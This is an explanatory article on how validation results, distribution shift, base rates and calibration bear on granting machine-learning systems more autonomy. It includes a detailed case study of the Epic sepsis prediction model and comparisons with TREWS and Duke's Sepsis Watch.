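# When measured reliability justifies giving an AI system more authority: validation, distribution shift and evidence from deployment

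## What validation measures and why it can fail to carry over

Organisations let machine-learning systems, programs that learn a rule from past examples, make decisions that people used to make or at least check. Hospitals use them to read scans, taxi companies to drive cars, and software firms to write and run code. To justify this, organisations usually test the finished system on cases with known answers, find that it gets, say, 95% right, and conclude that it may act alone.

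The 95% was measured on one set of cases, but a system allowed to act alone will face new ones, with nobody checking its answers. Many practitioners grant this permission gradually. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one interviewee who spoke about the energy industry wanted people to approve everything at first and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human". Whether that plan is sound depends on what the confidence is based on and whether the cases stay the same after human approval ends.

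### Levels of automation authority

Automation authority is what a system may do without a person approving it first. A system may advise, decide unless someone overrules it, or decide alone. Engineers have long used finer scales. The short history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a general framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The most important step on the ten-level scale is from level five, where the computer acts if a person approves, to level six, where it acts unless a person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approval a gate and the veto a switch. An inattentive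 person blocks every action under a gate but lets every action through under a switch.

Labels for these levels vary, and "autonomous" is an unreliable one. The American Medical Association's taxonomy of medical AI, *CPT Appendix S* (revised May 2026), applies the word even to Level I software, whose recommendation a physician must accept or reject. Level II software gives the physician a chance to cancel an action before it starts, and Level III software starts the action and continues unless a physician steps in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) covers agents that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and grades their autonomy by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have to ask before every action. On that view, a test score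 is one reason for choosing a level of authority but never determines the level by itself.

### What a validation study estimates

A validation study tests a finished system on cases that its developers did not use to build it. Ideally it would yield the expected error over everyone the system will ever meet. Nobody can compute that, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain, because it would require having seen all possible patients. The study substitutes the average error over the n cases at hand:

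R̂ = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the input for case i, f(xᵢ) is the system's answer, yᵢ is the truth, and L is the penalty when the answer differs from the truth. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then R̂ is the error rate, and an accuracy of 95% means R̂ = 0.05. This average is a fair estimate of future error as long as future cases come from the same population as the test cases. A larger test of the same sort reduces random error in the estimate but doesn't correct for differences between the test population and the population in use.

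Some validation studies test for a mismatch more stringently than others. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes internal validation, which uses the same patient population as development, from external validation, which uses new patients from another period or place. External validation is the harder test, but its data can share the faults of the original data. Dockès and colleagues point out that if patients with severe symptoms are difficult to recruit, every research dataset will probably lack them.

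Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a model "externally valid", because one external study covers only one place, one period and one set of measurement practices. They accept that good results from tens of varied sites, with little spread between them, would be reassuring. On this view, confidence in a model depends on how many relevant conditions its developer has sampled. The word "validated" does not show how many that is, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, 2024 guidance in the BMJ, warns that readers may wrongly take the word as a sign of approval for clinical use.

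### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system is tested on and the cases it handles in use. Let x be the input the system receives, such as an image or a set of blood results, and y the correct answer, such as disease or no disease. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input.

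Statisticians call it covariate shift when P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a company may test a speech recogniser on students and then sell it to pensioners. The pensioners' recordings sound different, but a given recording still corresponds to the same word. How much performance suffers depends on how much of the range of inputs the system has learned. In a simulation by Dockès and colleagues, a flexible model carried over to an older population and a simple linear one did not. But when they predicted smoking from real British health data, every type of model, including flexible ones, did worse if the age mix of its training sample differed from that of the test sample.

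A prior probability shift is a change in the base rate, P(y), while the distribution of features within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, a spam filter may move from an inbox where half the messages are spam to one where one in fifty is. Spam and legitimate messages each look the same in both inboxes, but a suspicious message is now less likely to be spam, so P(y|x) has changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(y|x) can change even when P(x|y) does not. Anyone who knows the new base rate can use Bayes' rule to correct the predicted probabilities without retraining the system.

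Concept shift is a change in the relation P(y|x) caused by a change in the world. The same house, with the same description, sells for a different price after interest rates rise. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learned to predict Covid-19 deaths from patients before vaccination and would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people had the vaccine. The scans and blood results might look exactly as before, so a hospital that monitors only the model's inputs would miss the change, which shows up in outcomes.

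Concept shift is also common, at least in tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 169 pairs of places or periods, drawn from US census and traffic data, in which a model's accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points from one to the other. In one pair, a model trained to predict incomes in California was tested in Puerto Rico. In most pairs, most of the loss came from a change in P(y|x). The researchers suspect missing variables, such as local economic conditions, which affect income but are not recorded in the table. They expect the problem less often with images, since a picture usually contains most of what its label depends on. They also found that a small amount of data from the new place helped a great deal, which supports local validation, meaning a test at the site where the system will be used.

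In practice the three kinds occur together. Site shift comes with a move to another hospital or city, population shift with a change in the people the system serves, and model drift with time. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists everyday causes. When a hospital adopts a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, a detectable result no longer means what it used to. When an urban hospital buys rural practices, its mix of patients changes. A routine update to the records software can change the definition of a variable. None of these events changes the model, and the people responsible for it may not hear of them. Developers and regulators try to limit the risk by stating the conditions of use in advance, as an operational design domain for an automated vehicle or an intended use for a medical device.

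### The base rate and the meaning of an alert

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. In an invented example, a system that scores 90% on both is run on 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic and on 1,000 people in a general screening programme.

| | Specialist clinic | General screening |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 2% |
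| True cases | 200 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Non-cases flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. In general, with base rate π:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The system is right in 90% of cases in both settings, but most of its alerts in the screening programme are wrong, while most in the clinic are correct. A doctor who reviews the screening alerts spends time on the 98 false ones, but if the system orders treatment itself, 98 healthy people are treated.

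Real systems show the same pattern. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, estimates that when software checks unselected emergency patients for bleeding in the brain, roughly 50 to 61% of its alerts are correct (its positive predictive value). It concludes that treatment decisions cannot rest on the software's output alone. Detectors of AI-made images do far worse when fakes are rare. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, which covers pictures of a common laboratory test, the best detector would have a positive predictive value of 19% if one picture in ten were fake, and about 1% if one in 200 were.

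These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, but a new site often changes them along with the base rate. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a Vietnamese case from 2022. Of the training images, 48.4% were abnormal, against 27.9% at the hospital that adopted the system. The hospital also used only one of the two X-ray technologies in the training data. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. The study could not establish how much of the fall each difference caused.

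### Averages that hide subgroups

Suppose that a system is right in 97% of cases in a group that makes up nine tenths of the test, and in 77% of cases in the remaining tenth. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95%. This average hides that the smaller group, with a tenth of the cases, accounts for 23 of the 50 errors in every 1,000. If the system is then used in a town where the two groups are equal in size, accuracy falls to 87% and errors rise from 50 to 130 per 1,000. Accuracy within each group is the same as before, and only the distribution of cases, P(x), has changed.

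The small group may consist of patients who share an age or a skin colour, or of cases that share a scanner model or a rare injury. Many of the abnormalities that the Vietnamese system missed were fractures of the ribs or collarbone, which made up only 0.46% of its training examples. In dermatology, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports lower performance on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. It also describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on a familiar set of images to 58.8% on a set closer to the variety seen in clinics. Balanced accuracy gives every diagnosis equal weight. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially hard to classify.

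Developers can look for such gaps if they record who and what each test case involved. Dockès and colleagues recommend scoring each site separately and checking the worst score, rather than pooling all patients into a single score. A gap in an unrecorded group will stay hidden in the average.

### No failures in the test

A test that ends without a single serious failure proves less than it seems to, because the true failure rate could still be above zero. If each of n independent cases has probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* solves for this bound for small drug trials and gets p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is close to 3/n for more than about 30 cases,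 an approximation known as the rule of three.

After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. Even at one failure in 10,000, a system that handles a million cases a year would fail about 100 times a year.

This bound holds only if the cases are independent. Ten scans of one patient, or a hundred rewordings of one question, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. The cases must also be of the same kind as the cases to come. Drug safety specialists apply the rule to age and sex groups separately, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 30 of the 300 clean cases were children, the bound for children is about 10%, and if none were, the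 test sets no bound for children. Finally, someone must have looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that any report of zero events raises the question of how thorough the detection methods were.

### AUC, calibration and the alert threshold

Many systems return a score or a probability, which a separate rule turns into an action. Two properties of the score matter, and a score can have one without the other.

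The AUC is the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only ranking, so it would not change if a software fault halved every predicted risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the system is well calibrated, about ten in a hundred patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the condition.

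Studies most often report the AUC, which tends to fall when a model is tested in new places. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart disease whose median AUC was 0.76 in their development data and 0.64 in external data. About a third of that drop occurred because the external patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank. In radiology, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 algorithms in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC.

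One reason is that a model can achieve a high AUC by relying on the wrong clues. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips in patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The random split that produced the 0.78 could not have exposed this because both parts of the data reflected the same scanners and ordering habits.

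Calibration is usually the more fragile of the two properties, and it often matters more for automated action because most actions depend on a threshold. If a clinic offers a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overestimates risk will cause many unnecessary biopsies however well it ranks the patients. The calibration of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, worsened over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, while its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. At the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. At the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Surgery had become safer, and surgeons may have grown more willing to operate on frail patients.

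*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds for 18 to 24 months. For a system that warned of patients about to deteriorate, the AUC fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. The calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below it when high predictions are too high and low ones too low, went from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. A hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed little in the first six months. The pattern was not the same in every system, and an imaging system lost more of its ability to rank cases than the others did. The study shows that performance can decay even when the software doesn't change, but four systems in one organisation cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

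Choosing a threshold means choosing which errors to accept. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not show how the system performs at the one in use. In *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, a 2026 study of software that detects an irregular heartbeat, the model found 58.3% of true cases at a specificity of 99.3% on one dataset, and 99.2% at a specificity of 89.7% on another. At a base rate of 2%, the first pair of figures gives a positive predictive value of 63% and the second about 16%. A doctor who reads every alert might prefer the second, which misses fewer than 1% of true cases. For a system that starts treatment without asking, the first looks safer because fewer of its alerts are false, though it misses about two in five true cases. A threshold chosen for an advisory system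 therefore needs to be reconsidered when the system's authority changes.

### What changes when the reviewer goes

Suppose that a system errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches four out of five errors, so that 1% of cases go wrong. Without the reviewer, 5% go wrong, although the system is no worse than before. If accuracy also drops to 87%, as in the example of the two groups, 13% go wrong, whereas the reviewer would have kept the figure below 3%. Review therefore prevents more errors during a shift that nobody has noticed yet than it does under ordinary conditions.

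The size of that protection is uncertain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, and notes that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions to review. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who relied too much on software for reading mammograms and became worse at spotting disease themselves. Where review has become this weak, removing it takes away little protection. But an organisation can know this only if it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch, which a validation study of the system alone does not do.

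Reviewers also produce evidence. Finlayson and colleagues observe that clinicians are generally the ones who identify and report problems with medical AI, by noticing when a prediction disagrees with their own judgement. Each time a reviewer overrules a system, the log gains a case with two different answers, which someone can later check. The log has no such disagreements when the system acts alone. If it wrongly clears a patient, the patient goes home without the further test that would have revealed the mistake, and the error may not surface until months later as a new illness, or may not surface at all.

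Outcomes can replace some of this evidence, but they arrive late and the system's own actions alter them. In Kopanitsa's study, confirmed outcomes took one to three days for the deterioration warnings and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic system in outpatient clinics. If a warning leads to effective treatment, the predicted event does not happen, and the correct prediction counts as a false alarm. Kopanitsa also found that missing inputs and late data tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in the patients' demographics did. A hospital can count both automatically on the day they occur, without a reviewer or an outcome, but the count does not identify which decisions were wrong.

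## The Epic sepsis model: accuracy lost at new hospitals

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection stops organs from working properly. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in deaths. But doctors often cannot tell when a patient is developing sepsis, so a reliable warning a few hours ahead would be valuable.

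In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a program meant to warn clinicians of sepsis. The program has the lowest level of authority, since it only sends an alert and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had tested it adequately.

### How the model works and why hospitals adopted it

The original model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk:

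risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Each x is an item in the patient's record, such as age, pulse, a blood result, an earlier diagnosis or a drug order. Each b is a weight that Epic estimated from past patients at three health systems, and the weights are the same at every hospital. The model calculates a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

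Hospitals had several reasons to turn on the Epic sepsis model. It came with medical record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used. International guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis, and federal agencies judge hospitals on how they handle it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that many hospitals adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

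### The Michigan study

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, or 7%. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, as University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* recounts. The researchers measured 0.63. With an alert threshold of six, their published figures imply these counts:

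| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors already knew about most of those cases, as only 183 of the 843 septic patients flagged had not received timely antibiotics. The alert might therefore have benefited one in every 38 patients flagged.

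Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the ward would use a higher one and see fewer false alarms. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that in real use the model would probably have found the 183 patients whom doctors might have missed.

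A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The explanation must lie in how the two sets of researchers defined sepsis, which scores they counted, and which patients they tested.

### Different definitions of sepsis

Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, the diagnoses a hospital enters when it asks for payment. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who was ill. The Michigan researchers instead used clinical criteria close to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare. For example, a patient counted as having sepsis if they had a diagnostic code, two signs of inflammation and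 one sign of organ failure, all within six hours.

A new definition of sepsis changes P(y|x) even if the patients have not changed. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts.

A definition can make a large difference. Dutta and colleagues ran a newer version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions:

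| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Only the definition differed between the rows, yet the AUC changed by 0.09. The typical warning time also changed, from 1.4 hours under the surveillance definition to 4.5 hours under SEP-1. A hospital that bought the model to improve its quality reports and one that bought it to treat patients sooner would reasonably judge it differently.

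The evidence for the original model is less conclusive but supports the same conclusion. Dutta and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and measured an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That study took place at a different institution, so the definition may not fully explain the agreement.

### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

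Epic's developers also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. As Singh put it, the developers had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model therefore could not learn from cases that clinicians missed.

This choice matters because the model's inputs include the orders doctors place when they suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 10:00 and orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a lactate test, which shows whether organs are short of oxygen. At 10:15 those orders raise the model's score, which triggers an alert. At 10:45 the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. The model is credited with predicting sepsis half an hour early, even though the doctor already suspected it when ordering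 the tests. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late predictions. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each one, they took the highest score the model had given before a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

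| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria, and a culture or lactate order typically came about 45 minutes before. The score in the middle row, from a test similar to the usual one for such models, therefore still includes credit for many patients whom doctors were already treating.

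The drop in the last row comes partly from leakage and partly from the record containing less information early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders when clinicians first acted, against 79 when the patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the rest from the Epic model's reliance on what clinicians do.

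Part of the accuracy behind the 0.87 came from doctors' orders, so that figure alone doesn't show that the model was good enough to start treatment by itself. If a hospital let the model act without waiting for doctors, the orders that raised its scores would no longer be there.

### Hospitals with sicker patients

The original model did better at some hospitals than at others. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer or having several illnesses at once was more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill. Cancer treatment, for example, can cause fever and abnormal blood counts without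 any infection.

Nine hospitals are too few to show which of these factors matters most, because hospitals that treat many cancer patients also tend to have more sepsis and more complicated cases. But the explanation fits what Dutta and colleagues found within a single health system. The newer model's AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

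The choice of which patients to include in a test has the same effect. Two thirds of the visits in that study were by people who went home from the emergency department without being admitted. Hardly any of them had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them below the septic patients. The AUC was 0.89 with everyone included, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, for whom a warning would matter more. Researchers have suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. The models probably do rank patients better there, but the hospitals with the most sepsis also have the most to gain from a warning.

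### How alerts distort later measurements

Testing a model becomes harder once a hospital acts on its alerts. Successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as the previous section described. With sepsis alerts, a false alarm can also look correct, because some definitions of sepsis include the treatment that an alert can prompt.

Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if clinicians order a culture of blood or another body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. If the patient's organ function has also worsened enough, the patient counts as septic. A patient's kidneys might be failing because of a drug, for example. The model raises an alert, and a cautious doctor orders a culture and starts antibiotics. The patient now meets the definition, so the alert is counted as correct. If nobody had seen the alert,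 it would have counted as a false alarm. A patient with real sepsis whom nobody treats is not counted as a sepsis case.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured for Epic's newer model at four health systems. As reassurance, they note that sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably after the systems adopted the new model, and that the older model had been sending alerts there for years, so alerts were not new to staff. Running both versions in shadow mode, with no alerts reaching staff, would have been a better design, but the researchers ruled it out because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

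A sepsis model's alerts can also complicate its retraining. Duke University Health System's Sepsis Watch uses deep learning, a method based on large neural networks, to warn of sepsis. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) warn that the system's alerts may prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis. If developers later retrain the system on those patients' records, they have to work out which treatments the system caused, which Sendak and colleagues describe as an unsolved research problem.

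### Alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic

In spring 2020 the patients changed faster than any retraining could have followed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that Epic's original model would produce at a threshold of six, with at most one per patient per day. They compared each hospital's figures three weeks before and three weeks after its first Covid-19 case:

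| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the total number of alerts. The extra alerts must have come from new patients or from existing patients who had become sicker. Many of the new patients had Covid-19, which, like sepsis, causes fever and breathing trouble.

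Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that the model was alerting too often, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. The study did not measure accuracy, so these figures cannot show whether the model had become worse at ranking patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but even those could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis and antibiotics do not work against viruses.

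The people receiving the alerts noticed the problem, and the model was easy to turn off because they were still diagnosing sepsis themselves. Statistical drift monitoring might have caught the change sooner. But if the model had been ordering antibiotics by itself, the first sign of the problem could have been a rise in prescriptions, when hospitals were dealing with many other problems.

### The version trained on local data

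Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

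A 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, found that Epic's models performed worse and much less consistently than the company had reported. The sepsis model's pooled AUC was 0.65. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and that researchers had since validated the current sepsis model at four health systems.

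That validation does show an improvement. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the new model locally. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In an earlier study of a single emergency department, published in 2025, Currey and Tarabichi measured an AUC of 0.90 for the new model and 0.77 for the original.

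Dutta and colleagues found that the model depends more on clinicians' actions than their summary suggests. They ran it in shadow mode, so its alerts could not influence treatment. Under Sepsis-3, excluding scores generated after an order for cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUC, but excluding those generated after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The new version seems to rely much less on doctors' suspicion than the old one did, but much of its information may still come from a doctor's decision to order a lactate test.

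False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value at the four health systems was between 13% and 26%. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, even though both had retrained the same product on their own patients. The researchers also left out septic patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early unless one is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

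Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training, again in shadow mode, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They first evaluated it in the usual way, using each patient's highest score, and found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. When they instead tested hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

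The usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it uses knowledge of what happened later. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began and ignored any false alarms from earlier in the stay. A nurse cannot ignore those alarms, since nobody yet knows when or whether sepsis will start. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing them for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppressed a later, correct one.

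None of these studies compared the second version with and without local training on the same patients, so it is still unknown how much of the improvement comes from retraining and how much from a better definition and a more flexible model. Dutta and colleagues' locally trained model had a better hourly result than the untrained version, reaching 0.84 when they scored individual predictions over eight hours, but the two studies calculated the figure differently. On the per-patient measure, the untrained version's 0.86 falls within the range of the four retrained ones.

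The effect on patients is also unknown. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and a model running in shadow mode cannot prevent any. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the original model's alerts began. They compared the periods before and after the alerts started, and identified cases by billing codes. Dutta and colleagues caution that a campaign against sepsis may lead staff to record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

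### TREWS and Sepsis Watch

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has stronger evidence on patient outcomes. Researchers studied it prospectively at five hospitals between April 2018 and September 2020, while it monitored 590,736 patients. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* reports that they focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed about 4,200 of these alerts within three hours and about 2,700 later, according to TechNewsLit. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The 2026 review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points.

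The study followed new patients in real use, which is a clear advantage over a test on old records, but it cannot establish that TREWS saved lives. All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones and had no group without TREWS. It also did not assign patients to quick or slow responses at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of a small or overwhelmed team that is slow to respond to an alert. Such a team may also give antibiotics late and miss other complications, so its patients would do worse with or without the software.

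The researchers adjusted for as many differences as they could, but adjustment works only for recorded differences, and a ward's workload at night may not be in the data. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look most likely to die. A trial that randomized patients or wards to have alerts or not would address both problems. Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, also took part in the research, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

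A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, credits the better results of TREWS largely to its developers' work with nurses and intensive care doctors. It contrasts TREWS with the Epic model at a large health system, where staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The explanation is plausible, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. Clinicians promptly confirmed about 60% of TREWS alerts, but that figure covers only patients who had sepsis, while the 13% includes false alarms.

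The main evidence on Sepsis Watch, Duke's sepsis model, concerns whether its accuracy carries over to other hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Across 205,005 encounters at four sites, the AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, far above the 0.63 for Epic's original model at Michigan. This shows that a sepsis model can still rank patients well after moving from a university hospital to a community one.

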